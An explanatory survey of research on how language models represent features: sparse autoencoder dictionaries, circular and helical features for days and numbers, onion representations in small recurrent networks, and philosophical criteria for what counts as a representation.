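For example, someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement could save a word by calling the pair a "pavementtree". But if they had to describe a tree alone, they would need a second word that removes the pavement, and these two words are no better than "tree" and "pavement". Combined words are useful only if the things they combine rarely occur apart.

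Real autoencoders are too small to contain every feature and only approximate the activations. Peng and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common features, and that larger dictionaries recover more. This would explain why dictionaries differ, and it also leads to three testable predictions. Features in a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones, dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts, and general features that disappear as a dictionary grows should eventually return.

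Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For comparison, the directions in which the activations vary most overlapped by at most 15%, and typically by 1%. As dictionaries grew, the latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate and then recovered. This decline disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, so at least some feature splitting may result from requiring too much sparsity.

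These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. Autoencoders could agree on a core of common features and disagree about thousands of rare ones, and larger dictionaries contain more rare features. But the match rates don't establish that the core features are atomic, since two autoencoders could make the same compromise. Peng and colleagues did not intervene on either model, so their evidence is about whether the models form these features, not whether they use them.

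The uniqueness theorem has an exception for hierarchies. Every greyhound is a dog, so no input contains "greyhound" without "dog". Suppose "dog" is (1, 0), "greyhound" is (1, 1), and a text about a greyhound contains both at strength 1, which gives (2, 1). We get the same vector if "greyhound" is instead (0, 1) and "dog" has strength 2. Both descriptions have the same features active on the same inputs, and for hierarchies Peng and colleagues prove only that an autoencoder will recover which features are active on which inputs. The activations alone do not determine whether the vehicle for "greyhound" is the direction (1, 1) or (0, 1).

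### What a complete list would leave out

Smith, who distinguished the strong and weak forms of the hypothesis, argued in 2024 that even a very long list of features might not explain how a network works. The success of sparse autoencoders shows that many properties have directions. But the plan to list all features also requires that everything the network computes with has a direction, and that we can understand each direction on its own.

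Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts for a network to represent. We could treat "dog", for example, as a simple concept or as a combination of breeds. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six directions are enough to describe any coloured shape. An autoencoder with nine latents could instead learn one for each combination, so that each coloured shape activates one latent rather than two. Its longer list of features would not show that the model represents colour and shape separately.

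Some directions might also have no meaning in terms of the input or output. A computer program that repeats a step ten times uses a counter, which makes sense only to someone who knows what the program is doing. If a direction in a network worked like this counter, the texts that activate it might seem to have nothing in common. Smith therefore thinks the meaning of a direction depends on how the network uses it, which may vary from one context to another.

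The most far-reaching part of Smith's argument concerns knowledge that a network doesn't represent explicitly, which Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls tacit. A chess program could look up a stored rule about how knights move, but it would then need a way to apply the rule. If that always required another stored rule, the program could never move, so at some point it must be built to behave correctly without looking up a rule. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it has searched through many possible continuations. Something in the program records the choice, but there may be no single state that represents the reasons for it.

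The Othello network, for example, has directions for the owner of each disc, because ownership changes during a game. The rule that a move must trap an opposing disc never changes, so no activation has to indicate it, and the network can follow the rule through the weights that act on those directions. An autoencoder trained on the activations would then have no feature for the rule to find. Ramsey and colleagues had the same kind of case in mind when they argued that a network might store propositions in its weights without a separate vehicle for each.

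If the strong form of the hypothesis covers only the features that activations represent, it is compatible with tacit knowledge, since all of those features could still be directions. But tacit knowledge undermines the idea that a list of those features would completely explain the model. A model might also pursue a goal without having a direction for it, so checking every latent for deception would not guarantee that the model never deceives.

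One reply is that a list can be useful without being unique or complete. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing its size to suit the task. Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, largely agrees. If a researcher finds a latent for deception and steering with it changes what the model does, that result holds even if another autoencoder would divide the activations differently. But a useful list is not enough to prove a model safe, because failing to find a latent in one dictionary is not good evidence that the model lacks the feature.

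### Directions chosen by their effects

An alternative is to choose directions by what later layers do with them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) does this for the words a model could say. The method, called the Jacobian lens, extends the approach of Hernandez and colleagues, who used a model's derivatives to capture single relations. It measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would change the last layer's vector, at the same token or any later one, and averages the results over 1,000 texts to give a matrix *J*. If γ is the output vector for a word, the lens vector for that word is

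*v* = *J*ᵀγ

The dot product of *v* with the activations estimates how strongly the activations incline the model to produce the word, now or later. Averaging removes effects that are specific to one text.

The method selects these vectors for their influence on what a model says, so a better test is whether they also affect reasoning that the model doesn't put into words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activations' components along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

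The researchers also compared lens vectors with directions found by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same unspoken concept. They split each direction into a part made of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer to the intended one in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from affecting the lens vectors in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. Most of what distinguishes a concept in the activations had little effect on this kind of reasoning, although an autoencoder would have to reconstruct all of it.

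The same content can also have different vehicles for different purposes. Researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The model must therefore use something other than this vector to continue the text.

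The lens does not provide a complete list of features either. It covers only concepts that the model can express in a single token, and its vectors account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. Only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder latents align with lens vectors. The lens also has more vectors than the activation space has dimensions, so the same activation can be written as a sum of them in many ways, and the researchers have to limit how many vectors a sum can include.

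The method also uses each vector both to read the activations and to steer them. Because *v* is a derivative of the output, it transforms like a probe, so the effect of steering with it depends on the choice of coordinates, as Yao and colleagues showed. The derivatives determine how the output responds to any small change in the activations. Many such changes would make "spider" more likely, and the derivatives don't determine which of them the model itself makes.

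## Circles, helices and curves: features that need more than one direction

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary lists single directions, so it may hide a feature that takes up a plane. Since 2024, researchers have reported several features in language models that need more than one direction, including days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Whether these features refute the linear representation hypothesis depends on whether "linear" means that each feature has one direction or that features add up.

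### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model uses two dimensions for the day of the week and places day *k* at the angle 2π*k*/7, with Monday as day 0.

| Day | *k* | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 1 | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 2 | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 3 | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 4 | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 5 | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 6 | (0.62, −0.78) |

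The model can move any day forward by two days by rotating its point by 4π/7, or about 103 degrees. This maps (*x*, *y*) to (−0.22*x* − 0.97*y*, 0.97*x* − 0.22*y*), which takes Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday.

No single direction gives the order of the days. Along the first axis, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62, and along any other direction the values rise for part of the week and fall for the rest. The model could instead place the days on a straight line, from 0 to 6, but then "two days later" would mean adding 2 on weekdays and subtracting 5 on weekends.

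Adding a steering vector doesn't work either. The step from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97). Adding it to Friday gives (−2.12, 0.54), which is closest in angle to Thursday, but the right answer is Sunday. The seven two-day steps also sum to zero, so averaging them, as researchers do with word pairs for gender, gives the zero vector.

The rotation is a linear transformation, and the same four weights work for every day. But "two days" and "five days" require different rotations, so to answer both questions the model has to combine the day and the number nonlinearly.

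### Irreducible features

Someone might object that the circle is just two ordinary features, one for each coordinate. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when such a division is legitimate. They call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift the coordinates so that it splits into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

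- The parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be.
- The parts do not occur together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

The coordinates of the days are not independent. If the first is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78. The second condition is harder to apply to seven isolated points, because a line through Tuesday and Sunday contains two-sevenths of the days. In practice, Engels and colleagues use a graded measure for each condition. The first is the smallest mutual information between the two parts under any rotation, and the second is the largest share of inputs that fall within a narrow band around some line. An irreducible feature has a high value on the first measure and a low value on the second.

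As Engels and colleagues acknowledge, these definitions are purely statistical and don't involve interventions. So they depend on the choice of inputs. For example, latitude and longitude would be far from independent in a list of Italian towns, because Italy runs from north-west to south-east. A different list could make them more independent without changing the model.

### The circles in GPT-2 and Mistral

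To find irreducible features, Engels and colleagues looked for groups of similar latents in sparse autoencoders. Two latents can span the plane that represents the days of the week, but both would have to be active for most days, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The autoencoder should instead learn many latents in that plane that point in similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting points.

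In GPT-2 small, one group contained the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The researchers had identified the GPT-2 circles by eye, but the circles also ranked high on a score that combined the two indices. Among 1,000 groups, the days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th, though another way of combining the indices put the months 105th.

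To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as expected from guessing, so having the circles was not enough to do the task.

In the two larger models, the researchers fitted a probe that predicts a day's two coordinates on a circle. They then moved the activations to the point for a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation vector.

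The probe's success doesn't by itself show that the days form a circle. Seven equidistant points span six dimensions, and a linear probe can project them onto a circle in any order, even alphabetical. Engels and colleagues fit the probe using only the five directions in which the activations varied most, which limits this freedom but doesn't remove it.

A second experiment is more convincing because it used the plane the autoencoder found. A linear map can stretch a plane but can't arrange scrambled days in a circle. The researchers measured the effect by the log odds of the original answer against the new one, so a negative number means the model gave the new answer a higher probability. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the average was −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with the probe. At layer 6, the same plane gave −2.32, whereas the probe from layer 8 had almost no effect.

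They also moved the point to other places in the plane, up to twice as far from the centre as the days, and concluded that the model reads the day from the angle. But a model that compared the point with seven separate directions and chose the closest would behave the same way. Activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday, and those for phrases such as "very late on Monday" lay towards Tuesday, which suggests that positions between the days are meaningful. This evidence concerns how the representation is formed, and the researchers did not test whether the model uses the intermediate positions.

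### Adding and scaling

Chris Olah responded to an early version of the study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He accepted that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had run together two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered the second much more important, and gave it two parts:

- **Composition as addition:** when several features are present, their vectors add up.
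- **Intensity as scaling:** making a feature more intense lengthens its vector without changing its direction.

Features arranged in a circle can still scale with intensity and add to other features. A faint mention of Tuesday might produce (0.31, 0.39) and an emphatic one (1.24, 1.56), which lie on the same ray from the origin. If formal style has a direction perpendicular to the circle's plane, the day and the style can be added without interfering. The circles in GPT-2 are consistent with this. Engels and colleagues found a further dimension for intensity that was related to the circle's radius, so the whole arrangement resembled a cone.

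Olah describes a multidimensional feature as something like a continuous collection of rays, each with a fixed meaning like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, so a linear probe for "Tuesday" can still work. Engels and colleagues now agree with the distinction, calling the circles linear in that they lie in a small subspace and nonlinear only in that it has more than one dimension.

Addition works between different features, but it can fail between two values of the same feature. Monday plus Wednesday is (0.78, 0.97), which is Tuesday's direction at 1.25 times the length. A later layer that read only this plane couldn't distinguish a text about Monday and Wednesday from an emphatic text about Tuesday. If a model can tell them apart at a single token, it must also represent the days in some other way.

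Intensity can also interfere with reading. Along Tuesday's ray, an ordinary Tuesday has a reading of 1, but a Monday at twice the usual intensity has a reading of 1.25. Olah considered adding a third requirement, that features be approximately linearly readable (Garg and colleagues call this linear accessibility), but was unsure whether it belonged in the definition.

The revised definition makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. Every feature lies in some subspace, even if that subspace is the entire activation space, so the claim has content only if the subspace is small and the feature adds and scales as Olah requires. The hypothesis could still be false, and Olah thought this would send researchers "back to the drawing board" on many questions, such as how to think about weights.

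### Why a curve might bend through extra dimensions

A circle needs two dimensions, but language models' circular representations of the days of the week use more. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots Mistral 7B's representations of days and months in three dimensions and shows that the loops weave up and down in the third, which earlier plots had left out.

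They suggest that the extra dimensions let later layers read more from the feature. Suppose a layer represents a quantity *z* between 0 and 1 on a straight line. A weighted sum can recover *z*, but not whether *z* is close to the middle. If the layer instead represents *z* on the curve (*z*, *z*²), the weighted sum *z* − *z*² is 0.25 in the middle and 0 at both ends.

Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as dates and the number of days between them. They assume that each value has its own direction and that the direction changes continuously with the value. It follows that the activations have the same topology as the feature, so a timeline produces a curve and the yearly cycle produces a loop. In GPT-2 small, the order of the years along the curve had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with their true order.

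Their second assumption is that, for nearby values, cosine similarity falls from 1 by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the distance between them. They prove that the length of a path along the curve is then proportional to the distance it covers in the feature. On our circle, two times that are *d* days apart have a cosine similarity of cos(2π*d*/7), which is roughly 1 − ½(2π*d*/7)² when *d* is small. Each day corresponds to a path of length 2π/7, about 0.90, so the path from Monday to Thursday is three times as long as the path from Monday to Tuesday.

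In a straight line, Thursday is only 2.25 times as far away. Churchland held that distances in activation space track similarities of content. So he may be right about distances along a curve but wrong about the straight-line distances that Laakso and Cottrell measured. Distances along the curve still depend on the choice of coordinates, though the circle remains a loop in all of them.

### Numbers on a helix

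Later layers need to read many different things from a number, such as its size, its last digit and whether it is even. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers between 0 and 99. They found that the activations for a number *a* in GPT-J had a component that grew roughly in proportion to *a*, as well as others that repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They described the activation vector as a weighted sum of nine fixed vectors, whose strengths are *a* itself and

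cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call a line combined with several circles a generalized helix. To add 27 and 15 on the circle with period 10, we add the angles for their last digits, 252 and 180 degrees. The result, 432 degrees, is a full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the angle for 2, the last digit of 42. The circle with period 100 gives the whole answer, since 97.2 plus 54 is 151.2 degrees, the angle for 42. But neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would give the wrong sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that models use the circles for accuracy, much as people use decimal digits rather than slide rules.

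"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a problem with the wrong first number, replacing the activations at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one, and measuring how much the score of the right answer rises. The table compares the helix's effect with that of inserting the real activation vector, its nine main directions of variation, or a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix.

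| Task | Real vector | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of *a* divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix captures most of what the model uses for addition and subtraction. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not capture this, and removing the original helix's dimensions harmed addition about as much as removing the entire vector. The nine main directions did better than the helix in three of the other tasks, so the model probably also represents something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

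Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Combining the angles requires products of sines and cosines, as in cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. They could not isolate the step that computes these products, so the evidence for the helices is stronger than the evidence that the model uses this formula.

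The helix refutes the claim that a number has one direction, but not the claim that representations are additive, because the activation vector is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors. Some properties of the number, such as parity, do have their own directions. The cosine with period 2 is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, while the sine is always 0. The effect of scaling is less clear. Doubling the vector for 3 would give it the linear component of 6 but leave its angles at those of 3, and replacing one number's vector with another's does not test how the model would respond to the doubled vector.

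Lee and colleagues list the helix among several nonlinear representations that come from a model's last layer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark first found the helix in GPT-J after the first layer, which weakens the evidence that such representations are typical of last layers.

### One curve or many features

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how a language model counts characters to predict line breaks in fixed-width text, such as source code and email archives. The paper describes how the model represents its position in a line in two equivalent ways, either by which features are active and how strongly, or by how far the activations have moved along a curve. The computation can likewise be described as a circuit of discrete features or as a geometric transformation.

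Both descriptions also fit the days of the week. An autoencoder might have one latent for each day, and a complete account of the calendar task would then list the answer for each of the 49 combinations of a day and a number. An account based on the circle needs only one rule, that the number determines the angle of rotation. Both accounts give the same 49 answers, but the rule also predicts answers for times between the days. To test whether the model follows the rule, one could move its activations halfway between Monday and Tuesday and ask about two days later.

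### Position as magnitude

The circles and the helix are compatible with addition and, as far as anyone has tested, with scaling. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that breaks the scaling rule. A recurrent network processes one token at a time and must store all its information about earlier tokens in a single activation vector, whereas a transformer can access earlier tokens directly. The researchers trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens from a vocabulary of 30.

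They expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. This was true of the large networks, but in the small ones a token had the same direction wherever it occurred, and the length of its vector indicated its position. Suppose token A has the direction (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1), and the first, second and third positions have lengths 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then gives

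1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs A, the token with the largest number, and subtracts (1, 0). This leaves (0.01, 0.1), so it outputs B next, and then A again. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

No linear probe can read the second token of a three-token sequence from this code. The second token is B when the first number is 0 or 0.01, A when it is 0.10 or 0.11, B again at 1.00 and 1.01, and A again at 1.10 and 1.11, so no threshold separates A from B. The second number doesn't help, because it is always 1.11 minus the first.

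Csordás and colleagues compared three ways of changing a token in the network's memory. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position (%) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens (%) | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| A scaled token vector (%) | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

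The last row alone does not show that a network has an onion representation, because the method also works on large networks that have a subspace for each position. For the small networks, the important result is that the other two methods fail. The researchers checked that the search for subspaces could succeed in networks of this size by testing it on small networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs. Decoding the whole sequence at once with linear or nonlinear probes also failed, but probes that removed one token at a time succeeded. The real code is less regular than the example because each unit can have its own scale.

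An onion representation is still a sum of vectors, so it meets Olah's first requirement. It fails the second because making the vector for A ten times shorter moves A to a later position instead of making it weaker. We could still treat "A in first place" and "A in third place" as separate features with fixed vectors, but they would share a direction, so we could not tell from the direction alone which feature was present.

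This is a real counterexample to linearity, but a limited one. The networks are tiny, and the encoding only suits tasks that retrieve items in order. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. *Order by Scale* later reported evidence that an attention-only transformer can encode ordered relations by relative magnitude, again in a controlled setting. Nobody has shown that a large language model relies on an onion representation.

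### Point, curve or subspace

These cases have different implications for what the vehicle is.

| Case | One direction per feature? | Adds and scales? | Candidate vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days and months | no | yes, as far as tested | a plane for the day, and a ray in it for each particular day |
| Numbers in addition | no | adds; scaling untested | a subspace of up to nine dimensions, and a point in it for each number |
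| Position in a small recurrent network | no | adds but does not scale | a token's direction together with a length |

For the days of the week, the vehicle for "Tuesday" is an ordinary direction in the plane. Two activation vectors share that vehicle if they have the same angle in the plane, whatever their distance from the centre. The plane itself is the vehicle for the variable "day of the week", and we can specify it by two vectors without mentioning days. Yao and colleagues likewise treat a multidimensional linear feature as a subspace.

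The curve, unlike the plane alone, specifies which points the model uses and in what order. Whether the curve is part of the vehicle depends on what the later layers do. If they only need to recognise each day, seven rays are enough, and swapping Tuesday and Friday would make no difference. If they compute the day two days later by rotation, the order around the circle is part of the mechanism, which is the kind of case that structural resemblance theories of content require.

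The helix shows that the representation of one number can contain several vehicles. A later unit that depends on whether the number is even can read one direction, while a unit that depends on the last digit can use the plane with period 10. The numbers 27 and 37 share a vehicle for the last-digit unit but not for a unit that responds to size.

In the onion representation, the network can read the third token only after it has removed the first two, and no direction or subspace belongs to that token. Smolensky's tensor products also stored several items in one sum, but fixed weights could extract any of them at any time. To identify the vehicle in the onion representation, we have to describe the procedure that unpacks the activation vector as well as the vector itself.

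## Whether a direction qualifies as a vehicle

Finding a direction, a plane or a curve in a model's activations is not enough to show that it represents anything. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) took three conditions on representation that philosophers widely accept and showed how to test for each in a language model. We can apply her tests to the sentiment direction because Tigges and colleagues both measured it and intervened on it.

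### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding divides a model at one layer into an upstream part, which produces the activations, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output. The activations represent a property if they meet three criteria:

1. They carry information about the property.
2. The model uses this information to perform its task.
3. They can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for a given input.

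The activations meet the first criterion if a probe can predict the property for new inputs. They meet it for sentiment, because swapping their values along the sentiment direction reversed Pythia-1.4b's classifications, which could not have happened if those values carried no information about sentiment.

Harding would test for use by removing the information about one property, leaving the rest of the activation vector as it was, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we remove the information that the subject is singular, the model should give each word about 50%. If it instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it still distinguishes singular from plural, so we must have damaged something else.

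Removing the sentiment direction eliminated most of Pythia-2.8b's above-chance accuracy, roughly as we would expect if the model had lost most of its information about sentiment. But Harding's test is stricter. She wants every plausible probe for the property to become less certain, not only the one whose direction we removed, because we don't know how the downstream part decodes the activations. Since the model still did better than guessing, some other probe could presumably still have detected sentiment.

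She also wants probes for all other properties to give the same results as before. Nobody can probe for everything, so she suggests comparing the removal with random changes of the same kind. Tigges and colleagues did this and found that removing random directions made almost no difference. This rules out general damage, but not damage to something closely related to sentiment, such as how emotional the words are.

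To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that its activations misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we would change the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, then see whether the model accepts the sentence.

We can do the same with the sarcastic "Oh, a masterpiece" in the film-review layer. Suppose the phrase produces (4.8, 1.4), which has a verdict reading of 4, and the model recommends the film. Subtracting (1.8, 2.4) gives (3, −1), which lowers the verdict reading to 1 without changing the style reading. If the model then stops recommending the film, the wrong verdict reading caused the error; otherwise, the error has another source.

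Tigges and colleagues, by contrast, showed that changing a reading can turn a correct verdict into an incorrect one, but they did not trace any of the models' own mistakes to a wrong reading. The sentiment direction therefore meets the third criterion only in principle. That is all Harding's definition requires, but the direction has not yet been put to her experimental test.

Some philosophers would drop the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. NETtalk, for example, could misrepresent a letter and still pronounce it correctly by luck. The paper also objects to defining representation relative to a task, as Harding does, which it thinks a general theory should avoid.

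In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) distinguish a representation from a mere cause by its capacity for error. They point out that probes and interventions alone can't establish what counts as an error. If both flies and bees activate a cell in a frog's brain, we can say that the cell represents flies and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents flies-or-bees and is always right. Similarly, the sentiment direction might represent favourable verdicts and be wrong about sarcastic praise, or represent praise of any kind and be right about it.

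Millière and Buckner choose between such contents by appealing to the state's function, meaning what training or another selection process has selected it to do. This favours the first answer for sentiment. Sincere and sarcastic praise tend to be followed by different text, so a state that separates them is more useful for prediction. Correcting a reading, as in Harding's test, provides evidence of misrepresentation only after we have chosen a content in this way.

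Shea's four conditions concern whether a description explains the network's success. The description "one direction carries the verdict, and later layers read it" meets two of them, because it leaves out the details of any particular network and applies to both GPT-2 small and the Pythia models. The numbers that specify the direction in one model would meet neither. The description also meets a third condition, because it captures part of the mechanism, as the removal experiment showed. It meets the last condition only partly. It helps to explain success on new reviews, because the later weights treat reviews with the same value along the direction alike, but swapping these values reversed only about half of the verdicts on phrases from real reviews.

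### A direction, a component and the weights that read it

Harding takes the vehicle to be the whole set of activation vectors that a layer produces across the inputs of a task, not a direction. She argues that a single vector has no information content on its own, because how much information a message carries depends on which other messages were possible and how we decode them. The same set of vectors can carry information about many properties, so on her account the representations of a favourable verdict and a formal style have the same vehicle.

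The direction view divides this vehicle into parts, which is useful because a later unit can respond to the verdict but not to the style. But "the sentiment direction" can refer to three different things.

| Item | In the film-review layer | Does it change with the input? |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | (0.6, 0.8) | no |
| The component of the activations along it | (2.4, 3.2) for both good reviews | yes |
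| The weights that read it | a later unit's incoming weights, 0.6 and 0.8 | only with further training |

A direction, a component along it and the network's weights are related roughly as a word, a printed copy of the word and a reader's ability to recognise it. The word "gift" is a type, and only its printed copies, or tokens, appear on particular pages and affect readers. A direction is also a type, and its tokens are the components that occur when the model processes particular reviews. A component can affect the output, and it can represent the review correctly or incorrectly. The component is therefore the best candidate for the item that represents a particular review as favourable. The direction specifies which components count as the same vehicle, and the weights determine whether the network uses them.

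This distinction reduces an apparent disagreement. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, propose that a model's activations refer to things and can be true or false, and they contrast these temporary states with the lasting weights. Beckmann and Queloz hold that, strictly speaking, a feature resides in the weights and biases. They mainly ask whether models understand, and they argue that findings about a model's internals bear on this question only given a theory of understanding. It makes sense to look for understanding in the weights because it lasts from one input to the next, whereas a judgement about one review is temporary, so its vehicle has to be in the activations.

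It is less obvious that a component is a real item. For the accomplished film, the units hold 8 and −1, and neither holds 2.4 or 3.2. We get the component (2.4, 3.2) only by treating the rest of the vector, (5.6, −4.2), as a separate part. Fodor and McLaughlin raised this objection to Smolensky's tensor products, and the same reply applies: the division is real to the extent that later weights respond to one part and not the other.

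Specifying the vehicle type also takes more than a single direction when features are not perpendicular, as with "cat" and "happy". We then need both the vector that earlier layers write and the different vector that later layers use to read the feature.

### Several kinds of vehicle in one transformer

In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that we should not expect a network to have just one kind of vehicle or one format (the way a system organises its vehicles). Languages contain both words that refer to objects and sentences that can be true or false, and the nervous system appears to use several kinds of vehicle. Mallory distinguishes the contents stored in a transformer's weights from those of its activations. Directions carry some contents, and distances between activation vectors carry others.

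A distance can carry content only if something in the network responds to it, and Mallory thinks attention heads do, because they take the dot products of queries and keys. Suppose a head's queries and keys preserve the circle for the days of the week, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). The dot product is 0.62 for Monday and Tuesday but −0.90 for Monday and Thursday, so the head draws more information from days close to the current one. This closeness is a relation between two days' vectors, so it can't be read from either vector alone.

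Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, which compress earlier inputs into one vector and have no built-in operation for comparing two embeddings. A recurrent network might learn to approximate the comparison with its ordinary units, but attention computes it directly. Changes of coordinates also cause less trouble here than they did for Laakso and Cottrell, because these dot products stay effectively the same.

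Mallory describes three formats:

- In a nominal format, the relations between vehicles mean nothing. Some ways of dividing text into tokens are like this.
- In an analogue format, the structure of the vehicles mirrors a structure in the world.
- In structural representation, the system also computes with the relations between vehicles in order to deal with the relations between the things they represent.

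Corey Maley disputes the distinction between analog and structural representation in a 2026 paper titled "Structural representation is analog representation". Two thermometers in different rooms illustrate the distinction. The height of each column mirrors the temperature of its room. One device turns on the heating in a room when that room's column is low. Another compares the two columns and sends heat from the warmer room to the colder one. For Mallory, only the second device involves structural representation, because only it responds to a relation between the columns. The columns mirror the temperatures in both cases, and Mallory holds that adding more mirroring changes nothing unless the system has operations that use it.

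Mallory does accept another of Maley's criticisms. Mallory had defined mirroring as a one-to-one match between vehicles and contents, which rules out two vehicles with the same content. Since a system could well have such redundant vehicles, Mallory now agrees that the mapping only needs to preserve structure.

By these definitions, the sentiment direction is at most an analogue representation. Its readings run from negative to positive, and later layers respond to them. To show that it is a structural representation, an experimenter would have to find a part of the model that compares the readings of two passages.

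Mallory's pluralism also bears on the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. If the distance between the vectors for two days represents how many days apart they are, then not every content has its own direction. A defender could reply that the dot product of the two vectors is just a step in a computation, and that the model represents the number of days only when a later layer writes the result along a direction. An experimenter could test this by looking for such a direction and removing it.

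### Whether the network exploits a structure

The philosopher Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a match between a system's internal relations and something outside it grounds representation only if the system exploits the match. Many structures match by accident. In his example, the distances between activation patterns in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies. He divides exploitation into causal sensitivity, meaning that later processing responds to the internal relations, and success relevance, meaning that the system does better at its task because those relations match something outside it.

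The colour of neurons illustrates a lack of causal sensitivity. Neurons might differ slightly in hue, and we could match the hues to anything we liked, but no process in the brain responds to them. For language models, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who found that some models answer questions about capitals by adding a vector to the activations, which changes the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the experimenters added the same vector in other prompts, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". The intervention often only moved the right capital up the list of likely words, and it had no effect in 37% of cases.

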